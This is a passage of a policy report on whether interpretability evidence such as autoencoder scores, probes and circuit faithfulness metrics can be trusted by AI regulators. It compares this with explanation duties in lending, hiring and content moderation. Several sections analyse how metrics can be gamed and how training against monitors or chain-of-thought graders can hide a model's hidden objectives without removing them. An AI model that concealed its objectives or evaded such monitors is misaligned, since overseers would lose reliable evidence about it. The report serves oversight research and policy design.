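When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds had explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four kinds reached an explained variance of 0.71. The fourth recovered only 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of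 them among the most common.

An autoencoder can have a good reconstruction score and still miss the features a regulator would most want to find. If a model has a feature for concealing its intentions, that feature may be active on very few inputs, so missing it could have almost no effect on the score.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model whose true features are unknown. They compared normal autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the second, the directions started at random and could move only slightly. In the third, the part that determines when each feature responds was random and fixed.

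The second version did nearly as well as a normal autoencoder. It scored 0.87 against the normal autoencoder's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts such as sentiment from individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

The concept test resembles the search for the best of 100 explanations. An autoencoder for this model has 73,728 features, and the test picks the one that best matches each concept. With that many to choose from, some will match by chance.

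The second version is not fully random, though, because its directions can rotate by up to about 37 degrees, and some of its success may come from what it learns within that range. The two fully fixed versions did worse on reconstruction. With one common design, the explained variance was 0.85 for the normal autoencoder, 0.79 for the second version, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the fixed ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a judgement on sparse autoencoders, which some researchers have stopped favouring for other reasons.

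A regulator could ask developers to report how far their score exceeds a random baseline. That margin would be more informative than the score alone, but only if the regulator chose the baseline. In the reconstruction test, a developer could truthfully report a margin of 0.27 over the weakest baseline or 0.06 over the strongest.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same case for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for coincidences, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. In a similar demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

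Its remedy is to run the same analysis on a random copy of the network and see how much of the result remains. For probes, this removed some false findings and made others much smaller. Effects that are large compared with chance but not with a random network are harder to handle. The AUROC floor of 0.95 in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would not identify these by itself, because AUROC measures a probe against chance.

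The paper calls this check a low bar. It can show that a probe's result depends on training, but not that the model uses what the probe detects. A baseline with all the weights replaced tests whether training mattered at all, while a baseline that uses an earlier version of the model tests what a later stage of training added.

### One circuit with several scores

A circuit is harder to submit to a regulator than an autoencoder score, but researchers also score a circuit's quality with a number. The usual test disables every part of the model outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept well-known circuits fixed and changed the details of this test.

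Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is "Anna". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

score = 100% × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

where F is the output when only the circuit works normally and M is the output of the full model. The researchers who discovered the circuit reported 87%. They had disabled whole components outside it. Their claim, however, was about particular connections between components. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead, the median score was well over 100%.

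A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it matches the model less closely than a circuit that scores exactly 100%. A regulator that set a minimum of 85% would still accept it.

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define such a test. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to disable components or connections, what replaces a disabled activation, and which word positions to include. They also decide whether the test should destroy the behaviour or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination.

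The order of the arithmetic can also change the score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. In the actual experiment, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can come from large errors that cancel out.

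Some of these differences are legitimate, because the tests check different claims. If researchers replace disabled activations with their average over similar sentences, the model keeps the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. If they replace the activations with zeros, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues confirmed that the choice of test affects which connections count as part of a circuit. They used tiny networks compiled directly from code, so the algorithms were known. In one network, a connection carried only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the activation from another input changed nothing, but replacing the activation with zeros broke the network, so the connection was part of the circuit only by the second test. They conclude that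 there is no best circuit for a task until someone specifies the test.

A developer can therefore raise a circuit's score without changing the circuit and defend each choice with a published precedent. Specifying all six choices in a technical standard would prevent this, but only for the claim that the specified test checks.

A higher score can also reflect a better method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits containing 5% of a model's connections, tested on the same kind of data used to find them. With a fast technique called edge attribution patching, 17 of 59 scores were below 0.3, and four were zero or less, which is no better than disabling the whole model. A refinement of the technique scored above 0.3 in all 69 cases, with a median of 0.90. A developer that switched to the refined version would be doing what a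 regulator wants.

Researchers have suggested checking whether a method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits repeatedly after small changes to the data or the settings, for instance by drawing 100 new samples from the same set of prompts. They used GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The circuits were often very different. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

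J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or one third. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report stability figures like this one routinely.

This would expose a developer that had picked a lucky result, but it would also give developers another number to raise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which uses the index to compare methods, notes that a method could game it by always selecting the same circuit, whatever the task. Such a method would score a perfect 1 without explaining anything, but it would fail a faithfulness test on most tasks, so the index is useful only alongside other measures.

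### Changing the model so that it looks interpretable

In all of these examples the model's ordinary behaviour stayed the same. A developer can also train or design a model so that its explanations come out better, but the model itself may have changed less than the explanations have.

Researchers at Anthropic tried to design more readable neurons in 2022, with a component called the softmax linear unit. It computes

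output = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a group of neurons, and softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1, with the largest input taking most. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first outputs about 3.5 and the others about 0.04 each. If all four receive 4, each outputs only 1. The design thus favours a few strongly active neurons over many moderately active ones, which should encourage the model to give each neuron a single meaning.

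The share of neurons that people could interpret rose, but the researchers suspected that the design had also hidden other features, making them harder to read than before. A regulator that counted interpretable neurons would have recorded progress whether or not they were right.

A more recent experiment measured the difference between a better explanation and a better model. In explanation-guided learning, engineers give the model the right answers and also a rationale, which marks the evidence it ought to use. The training loss is

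L = L_prediction + λ L_explanation

where the second term grows as the model's explanation departs from the rationale. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this makes models use the marked evidence.

Researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the garment. They planted shortcuts in the training images that often gave away the answer, such as a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the models on images where the shortcuts appeared at random, so a model would do well if it relied on the garment and badly if it relied on the shortcut. The rationale was an outline of the garment, which they knew exactly because they had assembled the images.

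Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of using the outline. The first adjusted the explanation during training, for instance by penalising the model for highlighting anything outside the garment in its attribution map. This increased the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the test with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. The second added pictures showing only the garment to the training images. Average accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points, and the models relied more on the garment when the researchers tested it and the shortcut separately, but the explanations improved less.

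The researchers chose λ using accuracy on the same test, which probably inflates both accuracy gains, including the small one from adjusting explanations. The images were artificial, so the results may differ for natural shortcuts.

In one case, the corner square gave away the answer 95% of the time and the researchers combined both kinds of training. Accuracy rose, the model relied more on the garment, and its explanations highlighted the garment much more. But the explanations became less faithful, as measured by altering the highlighted regions and seeing how the output changed. Dembinsky and colleagues think training increased the explanations' focus on the garment more than the model's reliance on it.

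A model without such training might give an explanation that highlights the coloured square. The explanation would look wrong but correctly describe how the model reached its answer. A regulator that rewarded sensible-looking explanations would lose this warning of what needs fixing.

Dembinsky and colleagues also found that the improvement depended on which attribution method was used to explain the model. They had trained with one method, and similar methods showed clear gains in how sensible the explanations looked. LIME, SHAP and a method that covers up parts of the image showed weaker and less consistent gains. An examiner could therefore check a model with a method that the developer had not trained on, at least until developers started training on several.

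### Keeping training away from the evidence

Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because training may remove the sign that the monitor detects but not the behaviour. Some developers have therefore adopted rules against training on the channels they use as evidence about a model. OpenAI's statement of September 2026 covers one such channel, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The statement concerns graders, the automated systems that score a model's work during training.

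Such a rule addresses the most direct problem. If a grader marks down suspicious reasoning, training will favour reasoning that looks innocent, whatever the model then does. The same applies to a probe or an autoencoder feature that a developer plans to submit to a regulator.

A rule about graders does not cover selection, however. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a hidden objective, and its probe misses the objective in 10% of such versions. If the misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version will pass. If the developer releases a version that passes, the filing will report no hidden objective, even though no engineer trained against the probe. Real versions would probably be more alike than this calculation assumes, so the chance that at least one passes would be lower.

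The rule is also awkward for a developer that finds a real fault. If a probe flags a problem, the obvious repair is to train the model until the probe stops flagging it, which the rule forbids. The developer can instead look for the cause in the training data, change the data, and use the probe only to check the result. But if it repeats this ten times and stops when the probe no longer flags the problem, it has come close to training against the probe by hand.

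Compliance would be hard for outsiders to check. Rerunning a probe on the finished model, as a verifier would in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, cannot show whether the developer used that probe during training. The verifier would need the training records, including records of abandoned versions, or a probe that the developer had never seen.

### When training for interpretability produces real structure

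A blanket ban on training for interpretability would prevent some improvements, because such training sometimes changes what a model does. The models that Dembinsky and colleagues trained on pictures of the garment alone relied more on the garment and performed better when the shortcut stopped working. The training worked best for shortcuts separable from the garment, such as the corner square, and less well for the tint, which covered the garment too. Dembinsky and colleagues add that adjusting explanations directly can be useful if the rationale reflects the real causes. They cite a study of cracks in materials that derived its rationales from the physical stress around the crack.

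Researchers at OpenAI recently trained small, sparse language models, in which most of the connections between neurons were fixed at zero, and then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task. The remaining circuits were small enough for people to follow. Many of their neurons corresponded to simple concepts, such as whether a piece of code had opened a quotation mark.

The interpretability of a sparse model is harder to fake than a readable attribution map. A map describes the computation, and training can change the map more than it changes the computation. Sparsity restricts the computation itself, since information cannot pass through a connection that does not exist. A similar restriction may have helped the autoencoder that recovered 99.9% of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features. They suggest that its fixed limit on the number of active features left it less room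 to find alternative representations.

Restricting the model does not guarantee success, though. The same autoencoder recovered only 43% of the features in the more realistic data, and the softmax linear unit was also part of the model's design. A regulator would still have to check that the readable parts produce the behaviour, for example by removing them to see whether it disappears and removing the unreadable parts to see whether it survives.

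Sparse models are also less capable than ordinary models of the same size. The OpenAI researchers found that larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but that it was difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of active connections. Frontier models are far larger, so requiring this design today would severely limit their capability. As a compromise, a developer might train a small sparse model to imitate its product and file the small model's circuits. Even if those circuits were entirely faithful to the small model, the regulator would still need evidence that the product works the same way.

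## Explanation duties in lending, hiring and content moderation

Some lenders, employers and online platforms already have a legal duty to explain their decisions or to publish evidence about the software behind them. Their record is the closest guide to how AI developers might respond if regulators required interpretability evidence. In most of the problems that researchers have found in these industries, firms complied only in form or decided that the duty did not apply to them, rather than rigging a score.

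### Decoupling

In their 1977 essay *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and departments because outsiders expect them. The policies often get in the way of the work, so staff keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A bank might write a long policy on explaining its decisions, appoint an officer to oversee it, and leave its loan software unchanged.

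Lauren Edelman, who studied how organisations respond to law, found a similar pattern among US employers. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination but did not define in detail what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and written grievance procedures. Outsiders could see these even if they did not change who got hired. Edelman called these structures symbolic and later argued that judges had come to accept them as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped decide what the law meant.

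In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why an inspection may not catch this. Auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. The organisation may then show them tidy records that have little to do with the work. Or it may reorganise the work around whatever the auditors check, which Power thought could do more damage.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two problems that earlier writers had tended to treat together. An organisation may adopt a policy and ignore it in practice, or it may carry out the policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. A lender has the first problem if its staff tick "insufficient income" on every refusal letter. It has the second if it spends money working out the correct reason for every refusal, then sends that reason in a form that no applicant can use. Bromley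 and Powell thought the second problem was becoming more common, because outside monitors can check whether an organisation carries out a procedure more easily than whether the procedure does any good.

In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts in Europe about the EU AI Act's transparency duties. One predicted "superficial explanations just to meet regulations", and another expected firms to choose easy but ineffective solutions because the requirements are vague. These are predictions from a small group (the researchers had approached 50 people) about duties that mostly had not taken effect.

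### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending in the United States. Amendments from 1976 also require lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, in a letter called an adverse action notice. Lenders must also send one when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be among the principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretations add that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender's scoring system penalised an applicant for the age of her car, the lender must tell her so, even if she cannot see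 what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

The law requires a lender's reason to be faithful, in this report's sense, even if it is not plausible. On paper, this is stricter than the EU's "clear and meaningful" standard. The law is less demanding in another way, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers decisions that use information from a credit agency. A lender that relies on an agency's credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. But listing those factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain only the agency's score, and the lender may have refused the applicant for some other reason.

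### From a scorecard to a notice

Lenders traditionally scored applicants with a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about the applicant. Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 180. An applicant has paid one bill late in the past two years, is using 80% of the limit on her credit cards, and opened her oldest account four years ago. The lender compares her with applicants who just passed:

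| Factor | Her points | Average points of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 44 | None |
| Total | 125 | 182 | |

The principal reasons are her card balances, followed by the late payment. The age of her accounts did not count against her, so the notice should not list it. Comparing her with all applicants might have given a different answer, as in the earlier example of income and time at an address.

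The lender then has to put these results into words. Most lenders match each factor to a standard phrase, known as a reason code. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists 23 reasons and a blank line for anything else, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The late payment fits the printed reason about delinquent credit obligations, but no printed reason describes the share of card limits in use. The nearest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be false because this scorecard does not consider income.

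If using less than 30% of her credit limits earns 80 points, an applicant could pay down her cards and pass with a score of 185. But if the notice gives her income as the reason for the denial, she may spend a year looking for better-paid work, which would not change her score.

Under the commentary on the sample form, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason if it is not the real one. Lenders have sometimes done so anyway. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the lender told a man that his credit references were insufficient, a phrase close to one on the sample form. The appeals court held that this was too vague or misleading to count as the specific reason for refusing him credit.

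*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) notes that lenders use the regulation's standard phrases, or similarly broad ones, partly to reduce legal uncertainty and partly to avoid revealing how they assess risk. These phrases can also help applicants, who may understand "late payments" better than the technical name of an input.

### What machine learning changed

Anyone with a scorecard's table can recalculate the shortfalls and check the notice. Machine-learning models predict defaults better but remove this check. Blattner and Spiess trained several models on the same US credit records. A logistic regression, a simple formula similar to a scorecard, used 44 inputs and predicted defaults with an AUROC of 0.820. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 652 inputs available and reached 0.871. Nobody can read the reasons for a refusal directly from such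 a model, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation.

The larger number of inputs also makes it harder to say which reasons are principal. Regulators discourage lenders from listing more than four. An older model might have one input for late mortgage payments, where a newer one has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Suppose an explanation tool finds that these inputs raised an applicant's predicted risk of default:

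| Input | Increase in predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Card balances | 4.0 |
| Recent credit applications | 3.5 |
| Short credit history | 3.0 |
| Low total credit limit | 2.8 |
| Payments 90 days late | 2.5 |
| Payments 60 days late | 2.5 |
| Payments 30 days late | 2.0 |

If the lender reports the top four inputs, the notice will omit late payments, even though the three late-payment inputs together added 7 points, more than anything else. A lender that grouped related inputs before ranking them would put late payments first.

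Blattner and Spiess report that lenders often group inputs, even with older models. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, so each lender decides what belongs in a group. The official interpretations forbid lenders to omit a principal reason, but this gives little protection if a lender can split an awkward reason into pieces too small to rank among the top four.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

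The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders have the same duty whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for them. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

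In a footnote, the bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not say how lenders should validate it.

Lenders had begun to use data that the sample form was not designed for. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concluded that they could not rely on the form's checklist when none of the printed reasons was accurate. JD Supra's *Creditors Using AI Underwriting Must Provide Specific Reasons for Adverse Action*, a legal commentary, describes the bureau's example of a lender that bases a decision on an applicant's purchases. The lender would have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods.

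The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 along with 65 other guidance documents, and *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list by the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated in April 2026, still shows them as withdrawn. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing the documents. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. The bureau withdrew them because of a general policy against issuing guidance.

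The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. The rule against simply checking the closest reason on a form also survives, because it comes from the regulation's own commentary. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. A lender could still be liable for an inaccurate notice, but it now has less warning from regulators that its explanation tool might produce one.

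### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test whether the tools lenders can buy identify the right inputs. Seven technology companies took part in the wider project, and five of them supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Mastercard's charitable arm, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures paid for the project, so some of the money came from the industry under study. Some of the results are unfavourable to the tools, though, and the report does not identify which company produced which result.

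The researchers sampled 3,000 people whom their XGBoost model would have refused because it put their risk of default above 10%. Each tool had to name four inputs that drove each refusal. Since nobody knew the true reasons, they used two tests to compare the tools with one another and with four inputs chosen at random.

The first test compared each refused applicant with the applicants most similar on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of the similar applicants too. The second test moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour and counted how often the predicted risk fell below 10%. The table shows averages for the logistic regression and for the two complex models, XGBoost and a large neural network.

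| How the tool chose four inputs | Look-alikes accepted: complex models | Look-alikes accepted: logistic regression | Refusals reversed: complex models | Refusals reversed: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly identified relevant inputs. LIME did barely better than picking inputs at random, and on average the changes it suggested slightly increased the predicted risk. On the logistic regression, however, LIME was better than SHAP at reversing refusals. A lender that checked LIME on a logistic regression and then upgraded to a complex model could have given applicants almost arbitrary reasons without changing its explanation software.

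Whether a tool used the sign of its SHAP values had a large effect. SHAP gives each input a positive number if it raised the predicted risk and a negative one if it lowered it. Four tools picked the inputs with the largest positive numbers. Two others picked the largest numbers regardless of sign, so they could list a long and spotless credit history as a reason for refusal. On complex models, these two did worse, with 15% to 24% of the look-alikes accepted.

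The look-alike test can favour an input that merely varies with the real cause, as income did with postcode in the first lending example. Blattner and Spiess therefore also compared each named input with the input most correlated with it. Changing the named inputs had more effect than changing their correlates for every SHAP tool that kept the sign, but for only 56% of LIME results on complex models.

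Even the best tools often disagreed. When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by a complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 inputs out of four. The overlap rose to about 2.3 if related inputs, such as different measures of loan balances, counted as the same reason. Much of the disagreement came from the model having many similar inputs, but two lenders with the same model and different software might still send the same person rather different refusal letters.

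Blattner and Spiess could not test the notices themselves because their data supplier had hidden the names of many inputs, which made it impossible to turn the results into reason codes. Their models were also simpler to build than those that lenders use in production. The study shows that some tools can supply good information for a notice, but not how much accuracy lenders lose when they reduce hundreds of inputs to four phrases.

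### Whether the notices help

US courts and Congress expected the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, to show applicants how to improve their chances, and to let them correct mistakes. Congress also hoped the notices would increase competition among lenders. The CFPB's 2022 circular lists these aims, but that doesn't show the notices achieve them.

Blattner and Spiess tested whether applicants can act on what they learn. They asked companies to propose realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The proposals worked for an average of 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with XGBoost and 27% with the large neural network. One company reached 98% on XGBoost, but only by suggesting an average of 235 changes per applicant.

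The companies also tended to name different inputs when explaining a refusal than when recommending changes. On the complex models, the two lists typically shared one input out of four, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. An applicant might therefore receive a correct notice from a lender that had done nothing wrong and still learn little about how to be approved. This is the second kind of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

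The case that notices help people correct errors is better. A refused applicant has the right to a free copy of the credit report behind the decision and can dispute its contents. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported on about 1,000 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. The credit agencies changed at least one report for about a fifth of them, and about one in twenty had their score rise into a better risk category. These people were volunteers, not refused applicants, so the study shows that credit reports contain errors worth correcting but doesn't show how many of them the notices help people find. A notice that names the wrong factor would lead the applicant to check the wrong entry.

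Explanation duties provide some of their benefit before anyone writes a notice. Blattner and Spiess report that developers of credit models in effect have to be able to defend each relationship in the model as intuitive. Some design models to be explainable, for example by constraining them so that an additional missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. Some lenders have limited or avoided machine learning because they were unsure whether they could explain it. Whether that is a benefit depends on the model they gave up, since a lender that keeps a weaker model will refuse some people who would have repaid.

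Under separate rules on discrimination, lenders have also dropped or altered the variables that contributed most to racial gaps in lending. When Blattner and Spiess followed companies' recommendations to remove a few such variables, the gaps hardly narrowed and the predictions became much less accurate, so knowing which inputs mattered most was not enough to show how to fix the model. Automated searches for a fairer model did better.

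Outright breaches are harder to count, because the applicant sees only the letter and few outsiders see the model. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told some lenders to test the methods they used to select reasons, which suggests those lenders had not tested them properly. Notices that comply but explain little are probably more common than false ones, since the rules allow broad phrases, but the figures in these studies are not enough to confirm this.

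### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if it has been independently audited for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

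The central number in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

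In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. They also found that the documents were often hard for an ordinary job seeker to find or use.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit may use no such software, may believe that its recruiters make the real decision, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

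Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or kept the results private. If some employers withdrew biased tools after an unfavourable audit, the law did some good that the published reports don't show. But the published scores would look the same if employers had just withheld the failures, like the developer that trains eleven probes and files only one.

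The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as might be expected when candidates rarely know that software has scored them. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. So some employers probably broke the law without the department noticing, even though it had checked them.

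### Platforms' statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict the users' content. Platforms must also send a copy of each statement to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. A statement includes the type of restriction, whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, and whether software made the decision. Platforms choose most of these entries from fixed menus.

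Amaury Trujillo and colleagues counted 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted under this duty in the database's first 100 days, or about 41 every second. That is too many for people to have written individually or for a regulator to read them all.

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from two early months. One of the most common reasons given was that the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, which gives a user almost no information about what was wrong with the post. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. A gap that large probably reflects differences in what the platforms thought they should report as well as in how much they moderated. X also reported using no automated methods.

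Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues analyzed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had improved transparency somewhat but gave platforms wide discretion over how to fill it in. Trujillo and colleagues compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the worst.

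Most of the failure here is empty compliance. A platform can submit a correctly formatted statement for every decision and still give the user a phrase that would fit millions of others. Some of the inconsistent records may reflect real breaches, but the cross-checks cannot show whether a platform misreported its decisions or misunderstood a field. Researchers have benefited most clearly, because the uniform format lets them compare companies, and they could not have found these inconsistencies without it.

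### What carries over to frontier models

A regulator of frontier AI could avoid some of these problems because it would deal with very few firms and models. It could read every filing, and it would know who had failed to submit one. If it listed the covered models by name, it would avoid the uncertainty in New York about which employers the law covers. Similar uncertainty could return if a licence depended on something the developer judges for itself, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability.

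Developers would also be tempted to use standard phrases in interpretability reports. A form with a tick-box for "no deceptive features identified" would encourage them to tick it whenever their tools found nothing, even if the tools could not have found any. The US rule on sample forms is a better model because it requires lenders to replace a printed reason that does not fit.

A ban on unexplainable models would be harder to copy. Lenders that cannot explain a complex model can fall back on a simpler one, since Blattner and Spiess's logistic regression lost only about 0.05 in AUROC. Frontier developers have no comparably capable model that people can understand, so a strict rule would stop a release and put officials under strong pressure to accept a weak explanation.

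The most important difference between explanations of lending decisions and interpretability evidence is who can notice a mistake. A refused loan applicant knows whether she paid a bill late and can object if the lender wrongly says she did, whereas a frontier developer's customers have no information that would contradict its claims about a model's hidden objectives.

The design of the FinRegLab tests would transfer to language models more easily than the notices would. Blattner and Spiess had no true answers to check against either, but they showed that some commercial tools did little better than random inputs, and that a tool suited to one kind of model failed on another. A regulator could run several suppliers' tools on the same language model, compare their findings with a random baseline, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model. That would at least identify tools whose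 results it should not accept.

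## How a standard toolkit becomes fixed

Blattner and Spiess's tests gave lenders a good reason to stop using LIME on complex models. But a lender also has to consider which methods its supervisor's staff recognise, which its software can run and which are on its auditor's checklist. If the staff, software and checklist are all set up for one method, the lender may keep using it after researchers have shown that it misleads.

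### From an example to an expectation

Suppose a supervisor issues guidance on explaining credit models and mentions one method as an example, without meaning to require it. Examiners take a course on that method because the guidance mentions it, and they start asking about it on their visits. Software companies add it to their products so they can advertise that the products meet the guidance. Consultants write validation templates, the forms on which a bank records how it checked a model, with a box for the method's output. A bank that uses another method has to leave the box empty and justify its choice to an examiner who may never have seen that method.

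A method can stay standard even if nobody believes it is the best one. Suppose a more faithful method would save each lender €10,000 in complaints, but the first lender to use it would have to spend €60,000 convincing the supervisor. No lender would switch alone. If ten lenders shared the cost, each would pay €6,000 and come out €4,000 ahead, but each would do better still by waiting for the others to pay. Refused applicants would also gain from more accurate reasons, but they have no say in the choice.

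### SHAP and LIME in finance

Finance is a good place to look for this process because supervisors there have examined firms' models for many years. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews five countries' guidance on model risk. It was written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Only a couple of the guidance documents mentioned explainability, but most implied it, for example by expecting a bank's directors to understand its models well enough to challenge them.

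Insurance supervisors have gone further and named methods. In 2025 their international association suggested that the use of a complex AI system "could be conditional on" the insurer also using tools such as LIME or Shapley values, which SHAP calculates. Two years earlier, Blattner and Spiess had published their finding that LIME performed poorly. The association warned that such tools have limitations and offered alternatives, such as choosing a simpler model or using the complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one.

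Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat one of the association's sample explanations, in which an insurer tells a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. She would probably take these numbers as facts about her premium. But SHAP measures contributions relative to a comparison group, so the percentages could change if the insurer compared her with drivers her own age instead of all drivers. If supervisors came to expect percentages like these, insurers would find it harder to use methods that don't produce them, such as counterfactual explanations.

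There is less evidence that examiners have learned these methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge regulators to train their staff to evaluate AI models, which suggests that many staff cannot yet do so. In a 2021 handbook, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. It withdrew the handbook in April 2026.

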